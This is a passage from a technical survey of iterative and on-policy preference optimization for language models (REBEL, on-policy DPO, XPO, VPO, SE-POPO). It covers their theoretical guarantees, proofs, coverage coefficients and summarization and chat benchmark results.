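2. Sum over the rounds. Each intermediate KL divergence appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. With D = KL(π† ‖ π_0) and η = √(D/T)/B, the average of E_π†[Â_t] over T rounds is at most 2B√(D/T).

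3. Isolate the error of each round. The shortfall of π_t is

   J(π†) − J(π_t) = E_π†[A_t] = E_π†[Â_t] + E_π†[A_t − Â_t].

For a response b, A_t − Â_t is the average of e_t(a) − e_t(b) over responses a from π_t. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the mean square of A_t − Â_t over responses from μ is at most ε.

4. Apply Cauchy–Schwarz to move from μ to the comparison policy. This bounds the error term by √(C · ε), where C is the coverage coefficient of π† relative to μ.

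5. Average over the T rounds:

   (1/T) · Σ [ J(π†) − J(π_t) ] ≤ 2B√(D/T) + √(C · ε).

At least one of the T policies does as well as the average, so its shortfall is of order √(1/T) + √(C · ε), which is Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues.

Their printed constants are larger. They have 10Cε under the root because they split the error in step 3 into more pieces. They also define C as the largest probability ratio, although the average is enough. They assume that π_0 is uniform over all responses, which replaces D with the logarithm of the number of responses. For 53-token summaries and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is 573, and with B = 1 and T = 100 the first term would be 4.8. A language model does not start out uniform, so D is more useful. B has the same weakness as V_max in the DPO bounds, because it limits the fitted values on every response, including those that never appear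 in training.

If T = 100, C = 10 and ε_stat = 0.05, then ε = 0.0025, and the two terms are √(1/100) = 0.10 and √(10 × 0.0025) = 0.16, which add up to 0.26. Further rounds reduce only the first term. Mistakenly using 0.05 for ε would give 0.71 for the second term. Including the constants from the proof, with B = 1 and D = log 10 (the value for the always-rare policy, whose coverage coefficient is 10), raises the first term to 0.30 and the total to 0.46.

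The theorem does not show that training in rounds reduces the data needed. If the trainer divides N scored pairs among T rounds, each round gets N/T pairs and ε grows in proportion to T. The T that minimizes the bound then grows as √N, and the bound falls only as N^(−1/4). Halving the bound takes sixteen times as many pairs, compared with four times for the fixed-data bounds.

### Why the errors average

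Each round's error enters the final average only once, because the sum in step 2 telescopes whether or not the fitted advantages are accurate. Errors therefore don't compound, even though an error in one round changes the starting point of the next. Errors also average in the last policy, which is proportional to π_0 · exp(Tη · f̄), where f̄ is the average of the T fitted rewards. Its reward error is the average of the individual errors, so errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

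If round t has squared error ε_t, the second term of the bound becomes the average of √(C · ε_t) over the rounds. Suppose one round in the example has a squared error of 1, while the other 99 stay at 0.0025. The term rises from 0.16 to 0.19. This assumes that later rounds still fit well on responses from the policy they start from. A bad round could move the policy toward text on which the regression works poorly, and the theorem takes the resulting errors as given.

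Step 3 also shows why one response in each pair must come from the current policy. The advantage compares a response with the average response of π_t, so the fit has to be accurate on π_t's own responses. If both responses came from μ, the bound would need a second coefficient for how well μ covers π_t. Plain DPO's guarantee is weak because it depends on this kind of coverage of the learned policy. REBEL avoids that dependence without pessimism, but it needs new scores in every round.

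Gao and colleagues also allow a substitute for π_t, but this introduces a factor equal to the largest ratio of π_t's probabilities to the substitute's. In one experiment they generate five responses per prompt and pair the best with the worst, so the worst of five is the substitute. The ratio can be large. If π_t gives a good response with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives a bad one, the worst of five is good only once in 100,000 draws, and the ratio is 10,000.

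### When the labels are preferences

If a Bradley-Terry reward exists but the trainer sees only annotators' choices, the DPO loss with π_t as its reference can replace the squared loss. The rest of the proof is unchanged, but ε now comes from the likelihood argument and again includes a factor exponential in the reward range.

The randomness in preference labels also slows learning. For on-policy training, in which both responses come from the current policy, Kim and colleagues find that the part of the error that depends on the batch size n falls as 1/√n with preference labels and as 1/n with exact reward differences. If a reward model supplies those differences, however, its own errors remain no matter how large n is.

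No reward function can represent preferences that run in a circle. For this case, Gao and colleagues use a response's win rate against π_t as its reward, so the reward changes every round. The goal becomes a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Their bound again has order √(1/T) + √(C · ε), but C is now all-policy coverage, because the strongest opponent could be any policy.

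This second guarantee covers an equal mixture of all T policies, not the final policy alone. This matters because the individual policies may never settle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated IPO and extends the analysis to DPO. When sampling and the reference both follow the latest policy and the updates are aggressive, cyclic preferences can cause lasting oscillations, while strongly consistent preferences can instead make the policy collapse toward a single response. The paper also identifies settings of the update strength and the sampling mixture that guarantee convergence.

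### REBEL on summarization

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with other methods on TL;DR summarization. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against human-written ones on 600 test posts. The results for Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Method | Win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 28.2% | 2.3 |
| DPO | 53.7% | 1.6 |
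| Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 1.4 |
| PPO | 67.4% | 1.3 |
| REBEL | 70.2% | 1.3 |

DPO used the original preference dataset, while the three methods below it in the table generated new responses and scored them with a reward model. The 9.4-point gap between DPO and iterative DPO therefore reflects both the new responses and the different source of labels.

Iterative DPO and REBEL are easier to compare because both draw two responses from the current policy and use that policy as the reference. Iterative DPO uses only the sign of the reward gap, while REBEL also uses its size, and REBEL scores 7.1 points higher. This difference may overstate the disadvantage of preference labels, because this version of iterative DPO always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner. Without Bradley-Terry noise in the labels, no finite reward gap minimizes the logistic loss. REBEL's lead over PPO is less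 certain. It shrinks to 78.1% against 77.6% at 6.9 billion parameters, and at the two smaller sizes REBEL has a slightly higher KL divergence than PPO.

The experiments also depart from the theorem. The summarization runs keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting 0.05 · log(π_t/π_0) from the reward model's score, so the reward changes from round to round.

### Moving the reference or keeping it fixed

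All the summarization runs set μ = π_t. The coefficient C then measures how well the current policy covers π†, and the theorem requires C to stay bounded in every round. If π† always gives the best response, exact mirror descent updates never lower that response's probability, so C never rises. In the toy case with η = 0.5, C falls from 10 to 6.5 after one round and to 1.7 after five.

Exact updates are unrealistic, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to approximate ones. For policies that are linear in fixed features before the softmax, the paper proves that on-policy REBEL reaches near-optimal reward with a number of samples and gradient steps governed by the base model's coverage. Resetting the reference to the latest policy makes this possible. The paper contrasts REBEL with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient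 method, on a problem where the base model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE first drives that probability down to an exponentially small value, even as average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent the collapse.

Kim and colleagues, however, regard the moving reference as a flaw. Repeating the exact update eventually puts all probability on the highest-reward response, whereas the KL-penalized objective's optimum, π⋆, spreads probability over many responses. They advise against resetting the reference in on-policy DPO for the same reason.

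The two positions are compatible because they concern different objectives. Concentrating on the best response is the goal when the reward is exact and only its expected value matters, but it risks overoptimization when the reward comes from a fallible reward model. Subtracting a multiple of log(π_t/π_0) from the reward, as in REBEL's summarization runs, allows the reference to move without this collapse. With exact updates, the policy then stops changing only at the optimum for a KL penalty with that weight.

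REBEL's chat runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct omitted this correction. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model for five rounds, REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9%. The win rate of a corrected version kept rising, to 44.1%. These differences are in the predicted direction but are about one point and are reported without error bars. On-policy DPO with a fixed reference reached 45.4% in three rounds.

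### Coverage improvement in on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues' main result (ICML 2026) explains why on-policy DPO can learn faster than DPO on fixed data, even without the exploration bonuses that other methods add. In each round, the trainer draws n pairs from the current policy, collects preference labels and minimizes the DPO loss on only the new pairs. The reference policy in the loss stays at π_0.

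The analysis uses policies proportional to π_0 · exp(θ · φ(x,a)), where φ is a known feature vector and θ⋆ is the parameter of the target π⋆. Let ρ_k be a bound on the distance from θ⋆ after k rounds, and let C(ρ) be the worst coverage of π⋆'s features by any policy within distance ρ. C(ρ) is at most e^(2ρ), so policies near the target cover it well. One round gives

ρ_{k+1}² = q · C(ρ_k),

where q is proportional to 1/n, up to a logarithm. As the policy approaches the target, its coverage improves, and the next batch of the same size contains more information about θ⋆.

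For illustration, take the upper limit C(ρ) = e^(2ρ), a starting distance of 3 and q = 0.01.

| Rounds completed | Bound on distance | Coverage of the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

A single fit to all 5n pairs from the starting policy would give a bound of 0.90. Matching the final bound of 0.11 with a single fit would take about 315n pairs.

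The batch must be large enough for the bound to start shrinking. With a third as many pairs per round, q is 0.03 and the first step gives 3.5, so the bound does not shrink. In general, n must exceed a threshold proportional to C(R), where R is the largest distance the analysis allows. Above this threshold, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor of order 1/√n.

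Each round fits the policy afresh against π_0, so earlier errors affect the result only through the responses they lead the policy to generate. The errors of successive rounds therefore neither add up nor average out, and the final error can't fall below the level set by the noise in the last batch.

If β is of order 1/R, on-policy DPO needs a total of order max(R²/α², C(R) · log(R/α)) pairs to come within a distance α of θ⋆, up to logarithms and factors of dimension. A method restricted to the starting policy's responses needs C(R)/α² pairs, so the coverage factor C(R) multiplies the accuracy factor 1/α². In the on-policy bound, these factors appear in separate terms, and the larger term determines the total.

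The omitted factors are too large for the theory to be useful in deciding how many labels to collect. In the most favorable case, the batch-size condition contains 52 · d², which is about 870 million for 4,096 features. The theory does suggest how to divide labels among rounds. Under a stronger assumption about how quickly coverage worsens with distance, large first and last batches with smaller ones between them are enough.

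The summarization experiment tests the mechanism fairly directly. One Pythia model trained for five rounds on fresh on-policy pairs, and another trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. The on-policy model made large gains in win rate and reward score, while the fixed-data model stopped improving early and then declined.

### Which pairs to sample

On-policy DPO draws both responses from the same policy. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) ask whether sampling the responses differently would let gradient descent reduce the DPO loss faster. They assume exact gradients, which amounts to having unlimited labels, so their result concerns optimization error, not statistical error. They also give every response its own parameter and assume rewards between 0 and 1.

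If the trainer samples all pairs of responses uniformly, the largest error in reward differences after T gradient steps is at most 0.588^T. A three-response example shows that uniform sampling can't do better than geometric decline. With a mixed sampler the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), so the exponent roughly doubles at each step. After five steps the two bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002.

The difference comes from the slope of the sigmoid. The gradient on a pair is roughly its reward error times the slope at its reward gap, so uniform sampling corrects pairs with large gaps more slowly. Sampling each pair in proportion to the inverse slope, which is e^x + 2 + e^(−x) for a gap of x, corrects this. The 2 comes from uniformly sampled pairs, and the exponential terms come from pairs in which one response tends to have a high reward and the other a low one. Every error then shrinks by the same fraction,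 and a suitable step size removes all but a remainder proportional to the squared error. Since the trainer doesn't know the true rewards, the practical version uses the policy's implicit rewards to choose the pairs.

With noisy gradients, the guarantee for mixed samplers is that the error falls to a multiple of the noise level within a logarithmic number of steps. Shi and colleagues tested an approximate version on two datasets, with one reward model providing both the labels and the evaluation. After three rounds, test win rates against the starting model were:

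| Dataset | DPO | On-policy DPO | Mixed sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 73.3 ± 0.5% | 78.3 ± 0.2% | 80.7 ± 0.8% |
| Iterative-Prompt | 79.0 ± 0.9% | 83.5 ± 0.9% | 84.4 ± 1.7% |

Most of the gain over DPO came from on-policy sampling itself. The mixed sampler's further advantage is clear only on Safe-RLHF.

### When static data work better

On-policy training requires a starting policy that sometimes produces good responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO on either the models' own responses or the existing responses in UltraFeedback (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ICLR 2026). The same preference model, PairRM, labeled both sets. The table gives changes in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points.

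| Starting model | Initial win rate | Static data | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after one static round | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

On-policy data were three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but less than half as effective for Zephyr. Training on on-policy data still improved Zephyr, but it made Phi-2 worse. After one round of training on static data, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own responses as from more static data.

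Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, a model needs diverse responses to learn what the annotator prefers, and in the second it benefits more from high-quality ones. To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of on-policy data, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. Llama-3's responses added 5.4 points when used at the start, about as much as Zephyr's own, and 8.6 points when used after a static round.

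The results also fit the coverage theory. A weak model rarely generates the responses that a good policy would give, so a batch of ordinary size may fall below the threshold for coverage improvement. Training on UltraFeedback's responses from stronger models can move the policy to a point where its own samples become informative. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion about optimization in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In a simplified model, more frequent high-quality responses strengthen DPO's gradient signal. Neither study measured coverage as the theorems define it.

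Sun and colleagues propose a quick test for choosing between on-policy and static data. For each prompt, the preference model compares the policy's responses with the static ones, and the trainer uses whichever source wins more often. The policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr, 66% for Zephyr after a static round and 23% for Phi-2. The test picked the better source in all four of these rows of the table. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the policy's responses won 58% of comparisons but static data then added 8.5 points and on-policy data 5.5.

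REBEL's theorem also allows one response in each pair to come from the current policy and the other from a static dataset that covers a better policy. These experiments did not include that combination.

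## Collecting data that explores beyond the reference model

If the starting policy almost never produces the responses that matter, a model trained on-policy can collect preference pairs for a very long time and learn nothing from them. Exploration methods change what the model generates so that informative pairs appear sooner.

### How online DPO gets stuck

Xie and colleagues prove that this failure can happen, using a problem with one prompt and two responses. The good response has reward 1 and the ordinary one ½. The reference policy gives the good response a probability of exp(−1/(8β)), which is 0.0000037 at β = 0.01. The policy class contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy π⋆.

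In this version of online DPO, each round adds one pair of responses sampled from the current policy and fits the DPO loss to all the pairs collected so far. Training starts at the reference policy, so the first pair almost certainly contains the ordinary response twice. The implicit reward difference between a response and itself is zero under every policy, so both candidate policies have a loss of log 2 on this pair. The gradient is also zero, so the policy doesn't change and the next pair comes from the same distribution.

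With probability about 37%, the good response does not appear in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005. During those rounds, the policy's objective value is at least 1/8 below the maximum. The actual shortfall can be larger. At β = 0.01 it is 0.375, because π⋆ has an objective value of 0.875 and the reference policy has 0.5.

Sampling from the current policy does not help, because that policy stays equal to the reference policy until an informative pair appears. Larger batches don't help either, since only the total number of pairs matters. Xie and colleagues note that RLHF with a separate reward model fails for the same reason. The result is compatible with the fast convergence that Kim and colleagues prove for on-policy DPO, because their theorem requires batches large enough to contain informative pairs, and here the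 required batch size grows exponentially in 1/β.

### XPO

Xie and colleagues' remedy is exploratory preference optimization (XPO). Round t has three steps.

1. Draw a prompt x_t, a response a_t from the current policy π_t, and a response b_t from the reference policy.
2. Ask the annotator to compare them, and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the next policy to minimize

   α · Σ log π(b_i|x_i) + the DPO loss summed over all pairs so far,

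   where the first sum runs over the reference policy's responses in rounds 1 to t.

After T rounds, the trainer keeps the best of the policies, as judged on validation data.

The added term, with weight α > 0, rewards a policy for giving the reference policy's responses a low probability. It implements optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning, which means acting as if uncertain rewards were as high as the data allow. The policy then either earns a high reward or collects new data that correct the overestimate.

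In DPO's closed form, a policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), equals the reward it is optimal for minus β log Z(x), the highest objective value attainable on the prompt under that reward. Only reward differences matter, so we can shift the rewards to make the reference policy's average reward zero. The average implicit reward over the reference policy's responses then equals minus the attainable value. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, XPO therefore picks the one that is optimal for the reward with the highest attainable value.

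In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, the log-probability of the ordinary response is almost 0 under the reference policy and −37.5 under π⋆. After one uninformative pair, the two policies have the same DPO loss, so any positive α is enough for π⋆ to be selected in the second round.

Now suppose the two responses have equal rewards, so the reference policy is optimal. XPO still tries the other candidate in round two, but nearly every new pair then compares the rare response with the ordinary one. Annotators choose each half the time, so the wrong candidate's DPO loss exceeds the reference policy's by about 0.031 per pair. The bonus gives the wrong candidate an advantage of 37.5α per pair. XPO therefore eventually drops the wrong candidate if α is below about 0.0008, and keeps it indefinitely if α is larger.

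The second response must come from a different policy, because once π_t almost always gives the rare response, two draws from π_t would again nearly always be identical. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both responses from π_t can prevent exploration even when the reference policy has good coverage. Their guarantee allows the second response to come from any fixed policy, or from some changing ones, such as an even mixture of all policies so far.

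### Implicit rewards token by token

The analysis also describes what the DPO loss does at the level of tokens. Let s_h be the prompt plus the first h − 1 tokens of a response, and u_h the next token. Let f(s,u) be an estimate of the total future value of adding token u to text s, and define

V_f(s) = β log Σ π_ref(u|s) · exp(f(s,u)/β), with the sum over tokens u.

The corresponding policy is π_f(u|s) = π_ref(u|s) · exp((f(s,u) − V_f(s))/β). The Bellman error at step h is the inconsistency between the estimate for a token and what follows it:

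δ_h = f(s_h,u_h) − r(s_h,u_h) − V_f(s_{h+1}),

where r(s_h,u_h) is the part of the reward that belongs to that token.

The scaled log ratio for one token is f(s_h,u_h) − V_f(s_h), which equals r(s_h,u_h) + δ_h + V_f(s_{h+1}) − V_f(s_h). Adding up the tokens cancels every V_f except the one for the prompt:

β log(π_f(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) = r⋆(x,a) − V_f(x) + Σ δ_h.

The implicit reward of a response is thus its true reward, minus a constant for the prompt, plus its summed Bellman errors. The optimal policy has no Bellman errors. Fitting preferences with the DPO loss implicitly pushes the difference between the sums for each pair of responses toward zero.

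The cancellation requires deterministic transitions, meaning that the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state. Ordinary text generation satisfies this, but a conversation with a user does not. Suppose a model asks a question, and the user's random reply determines whether the conversation's reward is 1 or 0. The model's log ratio was fixed before the reply, so the implicit reward is the same in both cases and cannot match both true rewards. In general, a Bellman error uses the expected value of the next state, and the difference between that expectation and the actual value remains in the sum.

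For ordinary text, the proof of XPO's guarantee uses only the case with no Bellman errors, which is the closed form from DPO's derivation. The token-level version extends the result to other problems with deterministic transitions.

### The guarantee and coverability

Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues assumes realizability and that β log(π/π_ref) stays within ±V_max for every response and policy. With a suitable α and probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that XPO returns satisfies

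J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

Each round uses one pair, so T is also the number of pairs. The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), whereas the number of pairs online DPO needs in the two-response problem grows exponentially in 1/β.

C_cov is the coverability coefficient of the policy class:

C_cov = min over μ of the largest ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x), over all responses a and all policies π in Π.

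C_cov measures coverage by the best possible data distribution μ, which nobody needs to know or sample from. For a single prompt, C_cov equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that response. Roughly, it counts how many responses policies in the class can favor. In the two-response problem, C_cov is about 2, while the coverage coefficient of π⋆ relative to the reference policy is about 268,000 at β = 0.01.

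The coefficient never exceeds the number of policies or the number of possible responses. But if the policy class is flexible enough to concentrate on any response, the coefficient is close to the number of responses, which was about 10²⁴⁹ for short summaries, so the guarantee is useful only if the class has more structure. When future values are linear in d known features, Xie and colleagues replace C_cov with a related coefficient of order d, and the bound becomes R_max · e^(2R_max) · √(d²/T), up to logarithmic factors.

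The bound is also loose on the problem that motivates it. With R_max = V_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and the hidden constant set to 1, it falls below 1/8 only after about 240 million pairs, although XPO finds the optimal policy after one pair. Online DPO's lower bound exceeds 240 million pairs once β is below about 0.006. Unlike that lower bound, the theorem's requirement doesn't grow as β shrinks further.

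### The proof

Let e_t(x,a) = β log(π_t(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − r⋆(x,a) be the error in the implicit reward of π_t. Let D_t = e_t(x,a) − e_t(x,b) be the error in the reward difference between responses a and b.

1. Decompose the shortfall. The objective value of π_t is minus the average of e_t over its own responses. For π⋆, the corresponding error is the same for every response to a prompt, so its average can use responses from the reference policy instead. Rearranging gives an exact identity:

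   J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π_t) = E_ref[β log π_t(b|x) − β log π⋆(b|x)] + E[D_t],

   where D_t compares a response from π_t with one from π_ref. The term with the logarithms is negative when π_t is more optimistic than π⋆. If π_t is the reference policy in the two-response problem, E[D_t] is zero and the optimism term is 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.375, the whole shortfall. No responses from π⋆ appear on the right-hand side, so the data don't have to cover them.

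2. Average over rounds. The best policy has a shortfall no larger than the average. Nothing telescopes here, unlike in the mirror-descent argument for REBEL, so the proof has to control both terms in every round.

3. Replace the error on new pairs with the error on old ones. E[D_t] concerns responses from π_t, but the trainer fitted π_t to pairs from earlier rounds. Call a response new until the probabilities that successive policies gave it add up to C_cov · μ(a|x). No single policy gives it more than that, so the total probability of drawing new responses over the whole run is at most 2C_cov. For the remaining responses, the earlier rounds supply enough data for Cauchy–Schwarz to bound the error on new pairs by the squared error on old ones, at a total cost of order C_cov · log T. Apart from logarithms and reward-range factors, this bounds the average shortfall by

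   (α/β) · C_cov + the average of Ψ_t(π_t), where

   Ψ_t(π) = E_ref[β log π(b|x) − β log π⋆(b|x)] + (β/α) · E_past[(implicit − true reward difference)²].

   E_past averages over the distributions that generated the pairs in earlier rounds.

4. Treat Ψ_t as an idealized loss. It has an optimism term and a squared-error term with weight β/α. At π = π⋆, the optimism term is zero by definition, and the squared error is zero because the implicit reward differences of π⋆ are the true ones. The minimum of Ψ_t is therefore at most zero. A trainer who could minimize it exactly would be left with only (α/β) · C_cov.

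5. Account for finite data. The trainer can't compute Ψ_t, because it contains the true rewards. But multiplying it by α/β gives α times a log-probability plus a squared error, which is XPO's loss per pair with a squared error in place of the DPO loss. The likelihood argument for DPO carries over to data whose distribution depends on earlier rounds. Inverting the sigmoid then multiplies the squared error by κ = 1/(8(V_max + R_max)e^(2R_max))². With the squared-error term reduced in this way, Ψ_t(π_t) is at most of order

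   (β/α) · log(|Π|T/δ)/t + V_max · √(log(|Π|T/δ)/t).

6. Choose α. Averaging over rounds and restoring κ gives, up to powers of log T,

   (α/β) · C_cov/κ + (β/α) · log(|Π|T/δ)/T + V_max · √(log(|Π|T/δ)/T).

The algorithm wastes rounds on overrated responses when α is large and explores too little when α is small. Balancing these two effects gives α of order β · √(κ · log(|Π|T/δ)/(C_cov · T)), and substituting this value gives the theorem.

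The right α depends on C_cov, which a trainer doesn't know, so in practice α has to be tuned. The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact minimizer. The optimism term makes the loss non-convex even for softmax policies with logits linear in fixed features, and Xie and colleagues expect minimization to get harder as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

### Three rounds on an eight-billion-parameter model

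Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. A preference model annotated a large batch of pairs in each of three rounds. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same setup and α = 0. Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark like AlpacaEval 2.0, and GSM8K tests grade-school math.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
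| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.5 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO scored about two points higher on both chat benchmarks. However, the authors warn that win rates can differ by three to four points between training runs with different random seeds, so these gains could be noise. Other researchers trained a model with four times as many generated responses, pairing the best of eight with the worst, and it scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

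The experiment is also a weak test of the theory. Both responses came from the current policy, the scheme the paper warns against. The weight α was 0.00001 in round one, half that in round two and zero in round three, so the last fit used the ordinary DPO loss. β was 0.1, whereas the lower bound for online DPO applies only when β is below about 0.087, for rewards between 0 and 1.

### Which response to compare against

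*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) independently derives nearly the same loss. Its method, VPO, fits a reward model by maximizing the likelihood plus a bonus proportional to the highest objective value attainable under that reward. Adding a constant to every reward would raise the bonus without changing the likelihood, so VPO requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. Written as a loss on policies, this becomes the DPO loss plus α · β times the trained policy's average log-probability on the calibration policy's responses. Reversing the sign of the added term gives a pessimistic method for fixed datasets.

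Calibration is essential because, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves, an uncalibrated bonus of this kind with a KL penalty leads to the same set of policies as plain DPO. Written in terms of the policy, the uncalibrated bonus is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π_ref under π_ref, which is always 1, so the bonus is zero. The calibrated bonus is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, which depends on the policy.

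For linear rewards, VPO's guarantee bounds regret, the sum of the shortfalls over T rounds. The bound grows as √T but is still exponential in 1/β, because it includes a factor of exp(2C + C/β), where C bounds the size of the reward parameters. With C = 1 and β = 0.01, this factor is e¹⁰².

VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this can keep it from finding a good response. Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a calibration policy that gives the good response more than half the time. If the first pair doesn't include the good response, that response's reward remains unknown. The bonus measures value relative to the calibration policy, so it is largest for a reward estimate that gives the good response the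 lowest possible reward and one of the others the highest. The next policy then almost never generates the good response, and comparisons between the two bad ones can't correct the estimate. With probability at least 0.16, the shortfall stays above ½ for ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the model allows. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing against the reference policy, as XPO does, has a different weakness. In Li and Yan's other example, the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two rare responses have rewards r_max and r_max − 2. If r_max is 10, the common response beats the best one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second-best about once in 3,000, so thousands of comparisons with the common response may not show which rare response is better. Li and Yan prove that a shortfall of at least 0.01 can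 last for a number of rounds exponential in r_max, provided the rare responses are rare enough. The shortfall is small and the proof gives it a probability of only 1/64, but the example shows that the e^(2R_max) in XPO's theorem is not just an artifact of the analysis.

Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from π_t with one from the previous policy, π_{t−1}, and to recalibrate the bonus in each round. The policy used for comparison then improves along with the current one. If the reference policy doesn't strongly favor responses that people clearly disprefer, regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on the reward range and the number of responses. This removes the exponential factor but slows the rate. Halving the average regret takes about 4.3 times as many rounds at β = 0.1 and eight times as many at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable.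 Their theorem covers a single prompt and treats responses as unrelated, so even a polynomial in the number of responses is enormous for text.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also pairs a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward and extends optimistic exploration to penalties other than the KL divergence.

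### Removing the exponential factor in the reward range

Xie and colleagues regarded the factor e^(2R_max) as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trainer who can choose the comparisons can avoid it. Finding a good policy requires comparisons between responses of similar quality, not estimates of large reward gaps, which take exponentially many comparisons.

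The SE-POPO method divides training into about R_max intervals. Within each interval, a fixed policy called the sampler generates the second response in every pair. The first sampler is the reference policy, and each later sampler is the policy produced by the previous interval. Training uses the DPO loss with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler.

The argument has three parts.

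- **Win rates are easy to learn.** The likelihood bound controls errors in preference probabilities whatever the reward range. If win probabilities are linear in d features, the total shortfall in win rate against the sampler over T rounds is of order √(dT), up to logarithms and a term proportional to β.
- **A weak sampler is easy to beat.** Suppose the sampler always gives a response with reward 0 and the best response has reward 10, so the best one wins 99.995% of the time. A response within ten percentage points of that wins about 90% of the time, which means its reward is at least 2.2. With that response as the new sampler, the next interval reaches at least 4.4, and after four intervals the reward is at least 8.4.
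- **Against a strong sampler, win rates reveal rewards.** The best response now wins at most 83% of comparisons, where the sigmoid is no longer flat. If a response's reward exceeds the sampler's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability.

The resulting number of pairs is of order d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. For R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000. The corresponding factor for XPO, (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max), is about 49 billion when V_max is also 5. The two theorems use different complexity measures, so these figures compare only their dependence on the reward range. Assuming linear win probabilities is also different from assuming linear rewards, because the sigmoid of a linear function isn't linear. An appendix extends the result to a more general complexity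 measure.

SE-POPO's theorem gives a bound for reward without the KL penalty and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. Li and Yan give a bound for the KL-penalized objective at a fixed β. They describe their method as the first with regret polynomial in all parameters.

The full bonus requires generating new responses during each fit, which was too slow for the experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the part that depends on the sampler's response b, σ(−β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))), and proved that the win-rate guarantee still holds when β is small. This simplified bonus is close to XPO's, since both lower the probability of the second response and their gradients are proportional for log ratios near zero. So the main difference in the theory is the changing sampler.

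They trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds with each method, using one reward model for all the labels. The table gives win rates on held-out prompts (judged by the same reward model), results on two public benchmarks, and average response length on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Held-out win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
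| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the held-out win rate matters most, because real training and evaluation would use the same annotators. SE-POPO leads DPO by one point on that measure. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is four points, but this is about as large as the seed-to-seed variation that Xie and colleagues reported for chat benchmarks, and the results have no error bars. Both exploration methods also produce slightly longer responses, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus, since longer texts tend to have lower log-probabilities.

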